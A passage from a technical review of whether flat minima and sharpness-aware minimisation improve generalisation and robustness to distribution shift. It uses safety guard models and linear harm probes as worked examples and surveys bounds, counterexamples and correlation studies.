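Cha and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw. As ρ shrinks to zero, C goes to infinity, because covering the space takes more balls as they get smaller. C should instead approach the confidence term for ordinary training, since SAM becomes ordinary training in that limit. They attribute the problem to the loose union bound, which adds up the chances of failure over all the balls, rather than to training on perturbed loss. They also note that the bound of Foret and colleagues behaves the same way.

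Loose bounds are common in this field. According to *Position* (2025), which reviews measures meant to predict generalisation, uniformly tight bounds are impossible for networks with very many weights relative to their data. A loose bound can still lead to a useful method, but it doesn't guarantee how well the trained model will perform.

### Does flatness help more when the shift is larger?

Even a tight version of the theorem would not support the original conjecture. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the theorem's flatness and distance terms do not interact. If SAM lowers the perturbed training loss from 0.30 to 0.25, the bound falls by 0.05 whether ½D is 0 or 0.6. Extra flatness therefore lowers the bound by the same amount on familiar data as on an unseen domain, whereas Cha and colleagues expected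 it to help more on the unseen domain.

Ramé and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of weight averaging, the method that Cha and colleagues developed from their theory. When the averaged models have similar weights, averaging the weights is almost the same as averaging the predictions. For squared error and M models, the expected error is

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

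plus a term that grows as the models' weights move apart. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, variance is how much the predictions differ between runs, and covariance measures how far two runs err together. With 20 models and a covariance half as large as the variance, averaging removes almost half of the variance. If all the models make the same predictions, it removes none.

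Ramé and colleagues prove that variance grows as the new inputs move away from the training inputs, though only for very wide networks whose training examples hardly resemble one another. This would make weight averaging more valuable when the inputs shift further, and the explanation doesn't depend on flatness. SAM doesn't get this benefit because it trains a single model. Good results from weight averaging are therefore weak evidence for SAM, even though both methods find flatter minima.

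Their analysis also shows that averaging can't fix errors from two sources. When the same inputs have different labels in the new domain, the error is part of the bias, which averaging doesn't change. The training labels also don't determine the correct answer for inputs that never occur in the training domain.

### A bound that tolerates small shifts

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, criticise Cha and colleagues for attaching flatness to an older bound without analysing how it affects performance under shift. Their own approach divides all possible pairs of inputs and labels into K cells. A model has tolerance τ if its loss on any example differs by at most τ from its loss on a training example in the same cell. With probability at least 1 − δ,

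L_new(w) ≤ L_train(w) + MΔ + 2τ + 3M √[ (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n ]

where M is the highest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. To find Δ, compare the share of training examples in each cell with the share of new examples there, and add up the differences.

The advantage is that movement within a cell doesn't count towards Δ. If every new prompt is a light paraphrase of a training prompt and falls in the same cell, Δ is zero and the paraphrasing adds no more to the bound than the tolerance allows. In the bound of Cha and colleagues, the same paraphrases could add the full 1, because the exact wordings never occur in training. Zou and colleagues also don't need to assume a single labelling function. Since the cells contain labels as well as inputs, changing a label's definition either moves examples into other cells and increases Δ, or forces the tolerance to be large.

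Another improvement is that the last term depends on the number of cells, not the number of weights, but it can still be large. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used 1,000 cells and 500 training examples, which makes the term about 5 when M = 1 and δ = 0.05. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million examples. That is realistic for a guard model, but dividing up all possible prompts might require far more than 1,000 cells. If the new examples fall in entirely different cells from the training examples, Δ is 2 and the bound is again uninformative.

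Zou and colleagues connect this bound to sharpness by proving that low sharpness limits τ, but only for a simple network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. They assume that the loss is convex in the network's output and that its curvature with respect to the input changes smoothly within each cell. They also assume that the worst training example in each cell is close to a point where the loss is lowest for that cell. The result holds only with a certain probability over the random hidden weights. Zou and colleagues derive similar relations for two other simple models and say that the field still needs a theorem with fewer assumptions for networks in general.

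A linear probe resembles the network in the theorem, because both train only a final layer on fixed features. But the probe's features come from a trained language model, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

"Sharpness" here means the total curvature multiplied by the squared length of the weight vector, which is not what SAM minimises. If SAM halves the total curvature but the weight vector becomes half as long again, this measure rises by an eighth.

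### Measuring how far the inputs move

Schapiro and Zhao use the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far examples have to move to turn one domain into the other. If every input moves by 0.01, this distance is 0.01, even where ½D would be 1. They assume a limit on how fast the loss can change when the label, the input or the weights change. For weights w_A in domain A and w_B in domain B, their lemma is

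|perturbed loss of w_A in A − loss of w_B in B| ≤ sharpness of w_A in A + O(‖w_A − w_B‖ + Wasserstein distance)

where O(…) hides constant factors. If a developer trains a classifier on A and uses it unchanged on B, the weights are the same and their difference disappears.

Sharpness appears in the lemma only because the perturbed loss on the left-hand side already includes it, so the lemma doesn't directly link sharpness to domain shift. With ordinary loss on both sides, the same assumptions give a bound without a sharpness term. The factor that multiplies the Wasserstein distance is a worst-case limit on how fast the loss changes with the input. Schapiro and Zhao use the same limit for all models, so this factor is no smaller for a flatter solution.

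Their theorem, which builds on this lemma, bounds the error on a domain in terms of the sharpness on that same domain. Nobody can measure that sharpness in advance for an unseen domain.

Schapiro and Zhao also extend the theory to gradual domain adaptation, in which a model trains on a series of unlabelled intermediate domains, using its own predicted labels at each step. Their bound shrinks at the same rate as an earlier one that ignored sharpness, but it is looser with finite data because it adds terms for the average sharpness, the size of the weights and how far the weights move between domains. They suggest that a tighter bound would have to use specific properties of the solutions that SAM finds, since the current analysis covers every model of the given type.

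### What the theory supports

These results are a reason to test SAM on unseen domains, but they don't show that a flatter guard model will make fewer mistakes there. The case for flatness is most plausible when the new inputs are slightly altered versions of familiar ones with the same labels, such as paraphrased or misspelled prompts. It is weakest when the definition of harm has changed or the inputs are in a language absent from the training data.

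## When does a flat minimum generalise badly?

A model at a flat minimum can do poorly on new data even when the definition of harm stays the same and the new inputs look familiar. One reason is that sharpness depends on the scale of the network's weights, which may not affect its predictions. Another is that a flat solution can rely on a spurious cue, because a cue that works throughout the training data makes it easy to keep the training loss low.

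### Rescaling changes sharpness but not predictions

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the best-known objection to flatness, the rescaling problem that ASAM addresses. The argument applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The smallest such network takes an input x and outputs v × max(0, ux), where the weights u and v are positive. Only the product uv affects the output, so the networks (u, v) = (1, 1) and (0.05, 20) make identical predictions on both training and unseen data.

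Their sharpness differs greatly. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, so the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Both networks have zero loss, but the largest curvature, u² + v², is 2 at (1, 1) and about 400 at (0.05, 20). Within SAM's default radius of 0.05, the loss rises to only about 0.003 around (1, 1). It rises to about 0.5 around (0.05, 20), because a move of 0.05 can reduce u to zero, which makes the network output zero for every input.

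Dinh and colleagues proved that if a minimum of a ReLU network has any curvature, the weights can be rescaled to make that curvature arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs. Every flat minimum that generalises well therefore has sharp copies that generalise equally well. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't distinguish them either, since this volume is infinite around every minimum they consider.

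The theorem shows that a model's sharpness depends on more than its predictions. Because these sharp copies were constructed deliberately, we can't conclude from it that the sharp minima training finds generalise as well as flat ones.

Adaptive sharpness, the measure behind ASAM, answers this objection. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, use a worst-case version, averaged over small groups of training examples:

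max over ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Here δ is the change to the weights, and δ/|w| divides each weight's change by the size of that weight. Multiplying a weight by c also multiplies its largest permitted change by c, so the permitted changes still produce the same set of functions. With ρ = 0.05, the loss now rises to about 0.003 around both (1, 1) and (0.05, 20). Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to the main rescalings in modern image networks and transformers, though only approximately in one case.

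Adaptive sharpness changes when we multiply a classifier's final output by a positive constant, which alters its confidence but none of its decisions. For a one-weight classifier and one harmful example whose activation is 1, the curvature times the squared weight is 0.28 at w = 4 and 0.0045 at w = 10. This product determines adaptive sharpness for small ρ. The second classifier is therefore about 60 times flatter by this measure, but it flags the same inputs.

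One remedy divides the outputs by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. This discards too much information when a guard model has only two outputs, "yes" and "no". After the division, they always differ by exactly 2, so the loss is 0.13 for every correct answer and 2.13 for every wrong one. The measure therefore can't be used to identify an example close to the decision boundary unless the perturbation pushes it across.

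Adaptive sharpness also corrects only for multiplying the weights, not for adding to them. If a guard model's final weights on some feature are 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", we can add 9 to both without changing any probability, because only the difference between the outputs matters. But adaptive sharpness lets larger weights move further, so with ρ = 0.05 the difference between the two weights can change by 0.07 when they are 1 and −1, and by 0.64 when they are 10 and 8.

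### The right measure depends on the data

Even a measure that ignores rescaling has to be the right one for the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this with a diagonal linear network, which predicts

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, where β_i = u_i v_i

The network is linear in its inputs, but training adjusts u_i and v_i separately, so its loss surface has curved valleys like those of a larger network. If the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the sharpness at a zero-loss minimum can be calculated exactly. When the weight perturbations are suitably scaled, the average sharpness over random perturbations is the sum of the absolute values of the β_i. The worst-case sharpness is the largest of these absolute values.

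These two measures can rank the same solutions in opposite orders. Suppose that β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both fit the training data. The average measure is 1 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so the solution that uses a single feature looks flatter. The worst-case measure is 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the solution that spreads its weight looks flatter. The average measure is the better guide if only one feature matters, and the worst-case measure is better if the evidence is spread evenly over all four.

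Scaling each perturbation by the size of its weight, as ASAM does, reverses the ranking again. The average measure becomes the sum of the squared β_i, which is 1 for the first solution and 0.64 for the second.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks on a task with 200 features, 90 per cent of them irrelevant. The average-case sharpness measure that suits such a task had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss, where 1 is a perfect match. The average-case and worst-case measures could move in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that no sharpness measure works for every data distribution.

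To choose the right measure for a harm probe, we would need to know whether the evidence of harm is concentrated in a few activations or spread over many. The new domain would also need to be similar in this respect.

### SAM on a linear probe

A linear probe is simple enough to derive exactly what SAM does to it. Let h be the activations for one prompt, y = 1 if the prompt is harmful and y = −1 if it is harmless. We leave out the constant b, so the score is w · h. The margin, y w · h, is positive when the probe is right, and the logistic loss is

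ln(1 + e^(−y w·h))

Its gradient with respect to w is −y σ(−y w·h) h. Dividing by the gradient's length leaves the direction −y h/‖h‖. If each example has its own perturbation, SAM therefore uses

ε = −ρ y h/‖h‖

and the margin at the perturbed weights is

y (w + ε) · h = y w · h − ρ‖h‖

So SAM trains the probe as if every margin were smaller by ρ‖h‖. SAM's first approximation introduces no error here, since no other change of length ρ would lower the margin further. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) derive the same shift from SAM's update rule in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*

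The amount subtracted depends on the activations but not on w, so scaling up w can offset it by making the probe's predictions more confident. Suppose every activation vector has length 10 and ρ = 0.05. SAM then subtracts 0.5 from each margin, so an example with a margin of 1 has only 0.5 left. Multiplying w by 1.5 raises the original margin to 1.5, which leaves 1 after the subtraction. The decision boundary, where w · h = 0, hasn't moved, so the probe makes the same mistakes on new data.

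This is consistent with theory about which solution training converges to. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) considers linear models trained with logistic loss on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin for a given length of the weight vector w, and SAM converges to the same direction.

SAM can still change how the probe gets there. Baek and colleagues prove that, among examples of equal length, the shift increases the influence of low-loss examples by a larger factor than that of high-loss ones. If ρ‖h‖ = 1, an example with a margin of 3 has 2.5 times as much influence on the weights as in ordinary training, while a misclassified example with a margin of −1 has only 1.2 times as much.

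This helps when the examples that the probe gets wrong are mislabelled. In a toy task with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, SAM reached a higher peak test accuracy than ordinary training, and the peak rose with ρ. When all examples shared one perturbation instead of each having its own, SAM did no better than ordinary training.

The same explanation doesn't apply to a whole guard model. In deeper image networks, Baek and colleagues found that SAM's advantage on noisy labels came almost entirely from how the perturbation changes the direction of each example's gradient. When they kept only the reweighting, almost none of the advantage remained. In a simple two-layer network, the change in direction acts much like a penalty on large activations and final-layer weights.

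### A flat solution that relies on a spurious cue

In this constructed example, a probe takes two features as input. The first is real evidence of harm, and the second is a surface cue, such as violent wording. In training, every harmful prompt has the features (1, 3) and every harmless one has (−1, −3). Both features predict the label perfectly, but the cue's values are three times as large.

We can now compare two probes whose weight vectors have length 1. The first uses only the real evidence, with w = (1, 0), and has a margin of 1 on every training prompt. The second points along (1, 3), with w ≈ (0.32, 0.95), and has a margin of 3.16, the largest possible at this length. With ρ = 0.1, SAM subtracts 0.32 from both margins.

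| | Evidence only, (1, 0) | Mostly the cue, (0.32, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.313 | 0.042 |
| SAM's perturbed loss | 0.408 | 0.057 |
| Sharpness | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| Margin after the cue flips | 1 | −2.53 |
| Accuracy after the cue flips | 100% | 0% |

The probe that relies on the cue has a lower loss than the other probe and about a sixth of its sharpness, so SAM favours it. When the cue changes sign, harmful prompts are politely worded, with features (1, −3), and harmless ones contain violent words, with features (−1, 3). The flatter probe then misclassifies every prompt, while the sharper one still classifies them all correctly.

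Ordinary training also favours the direction (1, 3), so it would have failed in the same way. The example shows that flatness doesn't prevent this kind of failure, but it doesn't show that SAM causes it. The flatness of the two probes in the table can be compared fairly only because they have equal lengths. The longer probe (10, 0) uses only the real evidence and is far flatter than either of them, just because it is more confident.

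A few counterexamples in the training data could reveal that the cue is unreliable, but SAM can make them relatively less influential at first. Suppose some training prompts have the flipped cue and the probe currently points along (1, 3). With a separate perturbation for each example, SAM increases the pull of the prompts that follow the cue by 35 per cent and the pull of the counterexamples by only 2 per cent. The reweighting that helps with wrong labels would then slow learning from the counterexamples. This is an inference from Baek and colleagues' formula, and they studied random label errors, not spurious cues.

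The result can change once the model has a second layer. *Minor First, Major Last* trains a diagonal linear network on a single example with the features (1, 2). Ordinary gradient descent tends towards a predictor that uses only the second, larger feature, but SAM can follow a substantially different path. This difference might help or hurt if the larger feature were a spurious cue, so the linear probe is not a reliable guide to deeper models.

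### Flat minima that fail without any shift

In the spurious-cue example, the new data come from a different distribution. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) show in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that flat minima can fail even on new data from the training distribution. They study smooth, convex losses under a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a given distance of the minimum.

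A flat minimum can generalise badly when no training example tests one of the weights. Suppose there are 10 training examples, each a random string of 1,024 zeros and ones, with one position for each weight. A one means that the loss on that example rises if the weight differs from zero. The chance that at least one position is zero in all 10 examples is about 63 per cent. When that happens, the corresponding weight can be 1 without raising the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples.

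Schliserman and colleagues make such a solution flat in every direction by adding a zero-loss region around it. The same problem also has a sharp minimum with the lowest possible loss on new data. This minimum is sharp because it lies at the edge of a zero-loss region, so moving outwards immediately raises the loss.

They also prove that sharpness-aware training can end at bad solutions. Gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss can reach a flat minimum and still have a high loss on new data. For SAM, they construct problems in which the excess loss on new data is at least of order η²r²T, where η is the learning rate, r is the perturbation radius and T is the number of steps. The excess stops being negligible once ηr is close to 1/(2√T), which is 0.005 for 10,000 steps. In the same setting, the error of ordinary gradient descent with a suitable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n,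 where n is the number of training examples. On another constructed problem, SAM ends at a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists.

These are extreme worst cases. The construction for SAM needs 2ⁿ × T weights for n examples and T steps, which is about 10 million weights for 10 examples and 10,000 steps, but more than 10³⁴ for 100 examples and the same number of steps. Schliserman and colleagues state that SAM isn't always worse than ordinary training. They rule out a general guarantee that searching for flat minima improves performance on new data, even for convex losses.

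In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found three outcomes for two-layer ReLU networks, which are not convex, depending on the data and the architecture. In some cases, flatness guarantees good performance on new data. In others, some of the flattest models do badly, and algorithms that reduce sharpness fail too. In the remaining cases, some of the flattest models do badly but these algorithms still find good ones, so something other than low sharpness must explain their success. So when SAM improves a model, the improvement alone doesn't show that flatness was the cause.

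### More data can lead to sharper solutions

Adding correctly labelled data is the most dependable way to improve a classifier, but it can lead to solutions that look sharp. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them on the loss surface of the smallest dataset. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could move before the training loss exceeded a threshold.

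In an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks trained on only 60 images found much flatter solutions than networks trained on all 60,000, when flatness was measured by the loss on those 60 images. But a simple network's test accuracy was 67.5 per cent after training on 60 images and 97.7 per cent after training on the full set. The better solution also existed on the loss surface for the 60 images, but in a region so small that training on them never found it.

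A likely reason is that a network fitted to 60 images has few constraints, so many changes to its weights don't worsen its performance on those images. Each new image rules out some of these changes. By the same reasoning, a guard model trained on ten domains could be better than a model trained on only one of them, even if it looks sharper on that domain.

When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images, training also reached sharp minima, and these did badly on new data. Among solutions found with the same data, the flatter ones tended to do better. Fan and colleagues therefore don't conclude that developers should look for sharp minima. SAM gave modest improvements. With 60 images, it raised the simple network's accuracy from 67.5 to 67.8 per cent, a small gain compared with the 30 points from more data.

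### Flat networks that only memorise

Researchers can use grokking to separate flatness from other possible causes of good performance. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones, then suddenly starts to get the new ones right after much more training. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. He trained them on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and used the rest to test whether they had learned the rule.

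Harwani compared SAM with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. SAM without weight decay produced the flattest networks, but none of its 180 runs learned the rule. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99 per cent did. In one setting, with a one-layer network and division by 113, the largest curvature was about 0.00003 for SAM alone at ρ = 0.5 and 0.055 for weight decay alone. The flatter networks trained with SAM got 42 per cent of new pairs right, while the sharper ones trained with weight decay got almost all of them right.

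Part of that difference may come from the scale effect seen in the linear probe. A network that memorises can keep growing more confident about its training examples, which lowers the curvature of the cross-entropy loss without improving any answer. If so, the measured flatness is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

SAM did help when combined with weight decay. Together they learned the rule in as few as a quarter of the epochs that weight decay needed alone. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so the combination took about half the computation in the best case.

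Harwani also gives a mathematical example in which you can't identify the better solution by its flatness. An input is a list of d values, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. One ReLU network memorises the training examples, using a separate neuron for each, and outputs zero for every other input. Another learns the rule with four neurons, one for each combination of the first two values.

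At the same scale, the network that memorises and the one that has learned the rule have the same total curvature. For d = 10, 100 training examples and a scale of 1, it is 12 for each. Weight decay favours the network that has learned the rule, because the squared length of its weight vector is only 16, compared with 9,200 for the memorising network. Reducing the largest single curvature favours the memorising network, where it is 0.12, compared with at least 1 for the other. SAM reduces this quantity when it computes each gradient on the whole training set, as it did in Harwani's addition experiments.

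To explain why SAM speeds up learning, Harwani proves that for some scales the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM would leave it sooner than gradient descent would. The explanation is incomplete because the theorem doesn't show that the correct solution stays stable under the same conditions.

### Could flatness still be necessary?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that flatness is necessary for good generalisation, but not that it is sufficient. They use relative flatness, which combines the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights, and they reverse the usual experiment by rewarding networks for being sharp.

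With this reward throughout training, an image network's accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 60 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent at best. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the figures were about 38 and 43 per cent. When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through, accuracy recovered and the networks became much flatter. For comparison, they also penalised the tight clustering of examples from the same class. This changed the clustering but not the accuracy, so interfering with training doesn't always reduce accuracy.

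A weakness of the experiment is that the reward used an upper bound on relative flatness, which is easier to compute than the exact value. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that two networks with identical predictions can get different values from this bound. One factor in the bound is the sum of the squared final-layer weights. In the earlier guard model, with weights of 1 and −1, that sum is 2. Adding 9 to both weights raises it to 164, but every probability and the exact relative flatness stay the same. Training that rewards a high value can therefore increase this shift without making the predictions any more sensitive.

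Opazo took 45 pairs of models with identical predictions and shifted one model in each pair until its bound was 100 times as large. After a single training step that included the reward, the two models' predictions differed in all 45 pairs. Subtracting the average weight across classes before computing the bound removed the problem. In ordinary image networks, without this deliberate shift, the bound was only about 10 to 12 per cent too high at the start of training.

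Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced the main effect. Networks trained with the original reward were 10.6 percentage points behind ordinary ones on average, and they gained 11.9 points after the reward was removed and some scheduled changes were made to the optimiser. But the runs did not consistently show the other claimed effect, that the reward makes networks memorise first and generalise later. The experiments don't settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

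Harwani's results make the claim harder to defend, because many of the networks that learned addition were sharp even by Han and colleagues' measure, on which lower scores mean flatter minima. With division by 113, one-layer networks trained with both weight decay and SAM at ρ = 1 scored about 2,070 on average. Networks trained with SAM alone at ρ = 0.5 scored about 0.3 and never learned the rule. Harwani doesn't treat this as a refutation, because the measure also changes with the network's confidence.

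The theory behind relative flatness also assumes that the training features are representative of the data the model will run on. Han and colleagues note that a flat model without representative features does not generalise. A guard model's training features may not be representative of inputs in a new language or attacks of a new kind.

Even if flatness is necessary, ordinary training may already provide enough of it. Han and colleagues point out that discouraging flatness does clear harm, while encouraging it beyond the usual level helps little. They suggest that relative flatness may be more useful for diagnosing a trained model than as a general training target.

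## Do flatter models do better on new data?

The evidence is mixed on whether a developer with fifty versions of a classifier could use the sharpness of each to pick the ones that will do well on new data. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues reported a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across many small networks trained on small image datasets. A 2023 survey of larger, newer models found no reliable link, and on some shifted data the flatter models did worse.

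### Rank correlation

These studies usually report Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Take every possible pair of models. A pair agrees if the sharper model also has the higher test error, and disagrees if the sharper model has the lower error. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when ranking models by sharpness and by test error gives the same order, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If flatter models do better, τ should be positive. For example, suppose three models have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10, 30 and 20 per cent. Two of the three pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

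Small values of τ are weak evidence of a relationship. At τ = 0.04, 52 per cent of pairs agree, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 50 models and no real relationship, τ would still have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

### The 2023 survey

Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used the diagonal linear network to show that the right measure depends on the data, also surveyed three collections of transformers:

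- 56 vision transformers, trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with different settings. Their test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. One was the original, and the other 71 had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

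The researchers tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp models do too. In each comparison, they used models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples.

Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness. For the image models, each weight could change by at most 0.2 per cent of its own size. They computed sharpness with and without normalising the outputs, which corrects for differences in confidence. The table gives τ for the original test set and some of the shifted ones. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the same objects, ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and HANS contains sentence pairs that test whether models rely on shared words.

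| Models | Outputs normalised | Original test set | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | No | −0.42 | −0.27 (ImageNet-R), −0.41 (ImageNet-A) |
| Vision transformers | Yes | 0.08 | 0.09 (ImageNet-R), −0.07 (ImageNet-A) |
| CLIP | No | 0.20 | −0.51 (ImageNet-R), −0.58 (ImageNet-A) |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.04 | −0.39 (ImageNet-R), −0.41 (ImageNet-A) |
| BERT | No | 0.04 | −0.24 (HANS, lexical), −0.22 (HANS, subsequence) |
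| BERT | Yes | 0.04 | −0.09 (HANS, lexical), −0.14 (HANS, subsequence) |

The most surprising results are for CLIP, where the flatter model had the higher error on ImageNet-A in 79 per cent of model pairs (τ = −0.58). Most other versions of the sharpness measure also gave negative correlations for CLIP on the shifted images, though a few were positive.

For the vision transformers, even the sign of the correlation depended on the measure. Average-case sharpness, which uses random perturbations, gave 0.46 on ImageNet with normalised outputs and −0.55 without. The 0.46 is the best result for flatness in the survey, and the same measure gave 0.31 to 0.44 on the five other image sets. But it gave −0.11 on ImageNet for similar transformers that had first trained on a larger dataset, so a developer could not have known in advance when to trust it. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none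 of the three collections supports either hypothesis.

### Large learning rates can flatten a model and damage it

The learning rate probably explains much of the CLIP result. On the loss ½λw², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If the curvature λ is above 2/η, w moves further from the minimum at every step, so training can't settle there. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 lowers this limit on curvature from 20 to 2. Larger rates therefore tend to lead to flatter minima, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same tendency for adaptive sharpness.

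In fine-tuning, a larger learning rate also moves the weights further from their pretrained values. CLIP learned its features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and they work well on unusual images, but fine-tuning at a high learning rate damages them. The high rate therefore makes the model flatter and also raises its error on shifted images, so flatness correlates with higher error on these images even if it doesn't cause the error. A network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to damage, and a large learning rate can improve it.

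Guard models are also fine-tuned from pretrained models, so a comparison of their sharpness would need to hold the learning rate fixed. Otherwise, the results might mostly reflect which models were trained with a higher rate.

A single sharpness value for the whole network can also hide differences between layers. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied mixing fine-tuned CLIP weights with the original ones, a common way to recover robustness lost in fine-tuning. For only some of the nine fine-tuned models did any mixture do better on ImageNet-A than the original CLIP. Overall sharpness, measured on ImageNet-A itself, didn't predict which models would benefit.

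Of four models examined more closely, the two that failed each had at least one layer with almost no sharpness. Setting a random half of the weights in such layers to zero before mixing prevented the collapse in accuracy. In the successful models, a layer with almost no sharpness appeared at the best mixture, just before accuracy began to fall. Extreme flatness in one layer might therefore be a warning sign, but the evidence is weak because it covers only four models and includes no correlation coefficient.

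### Text classifiers that differ only in their random seed

Learning rate can't explain the BERT results, because it was the same in every run. Tom McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, changing only the random seed, which determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose 50 of these models at random. All 50 did about equally well on new MNLI pairs.

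The models differed greatly on HANS, with errors ranging from 45 to 95 per cent on the subset that tests for a lexical shortcut. A model that takes this shortcut only checks for shared words, so it wrongly concludes that "The lawyer thanked the judge" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". The correlation between error and worst-case sharpness didn't exceed 0.04 on MNLI or on any HANS subset. Average-case sharpness was more strongly correlated with error on the lexical subset, but there the flatter models tended to have higher error, with a τ as low as −0.58.

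Of the three collections, the BERT models are the closest to safety classifiers. Many guard models are also fine-tuned language models, and one that flags "How can I kill a Python process?" makes much the same mistake as a BERT model that only checks for shared words. Neither ordinary test accuracy nor sharpness identifies which BERT models rely on the shortcut. The comparison is limited because BERT is much smaller than today's guard models and the task has nothing to do with harm.

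The region of the loss surface where a model ends up may be more informative than sharpness. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) grouped fine-tuned text classifiers into basins, where two models share a basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Models in the larger basin tended to use sentence structure, while those in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Basin membership predicted performance on the lexical part of HANS better than sharpness did. The two groups also differed on ordinary test data, so membership may partly reflect how good the models are overall.

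### Comparisons within one training recipe

Sharpness is a better guide to test error when the models are more alike. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. They varied the learning rate, data augmentation, SAM's radius and the use of mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among convolutional networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation (τ) was 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 without.

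Four imaginary models show how this can happen. Two trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and errors of 10 and 12 per cent. Two trained with augmentation have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 5 and 6 per cent. Within each group, the flatter model is better. But in all four pairs that mix the groups, the flatter model is worse, so τ for the whole set is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

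The vision transformers didn't show a strong positive correlation even within these groups. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that existing measures fail on transformers because they overlook symmetries in the attention mechanism. Attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other without changing the scores. Adaptive sharpness corrects for simple rescaling but not for all of these transformations. Da Silva and colleagues define sharpness on a space where all equivalent weights count as the same point. Poor measurement could therefore explain some of the weak correlations in transformers, but not the reversal in convolutional networks.

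*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) gives flatness more support, also within narrow limits. It studies Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions in each weight matrix. The researchers trained a small image network 64 times with each optimiser on CIFAR-10, then compared adaptive sharpness with the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus validation accuracy).

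With a fixed learning rate, the Pearson correlation between sharpness and the gap was between 0.45 and 0.69 within each optimiser. Squaring these values shows that a linear relationship with sharpness accounted for about 20 to 48 per cent of the variation in the gap.

The relationship didn't hold across optimisers. One version of Muon found solutions with less than half the adaptive sharpness of Adam's, but its average gap was 7 percentage points and Adam's was 4. When the learning rate decayed during training, every optimiser reached higher accuracy, but Čović and colleagues no longer found the predicted correlation. They didn't test shifted data. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good model, since a network that does equally badly on training and validation data has no gap.

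### Better models can be sharper

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, controlled their comparisons more tightly. For each of ten seeds, they gave every training method the same starting weights and the same order of examples. They measured sharpness in several ways, including the Fisher-Rao norm, which doesn't change when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to match. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

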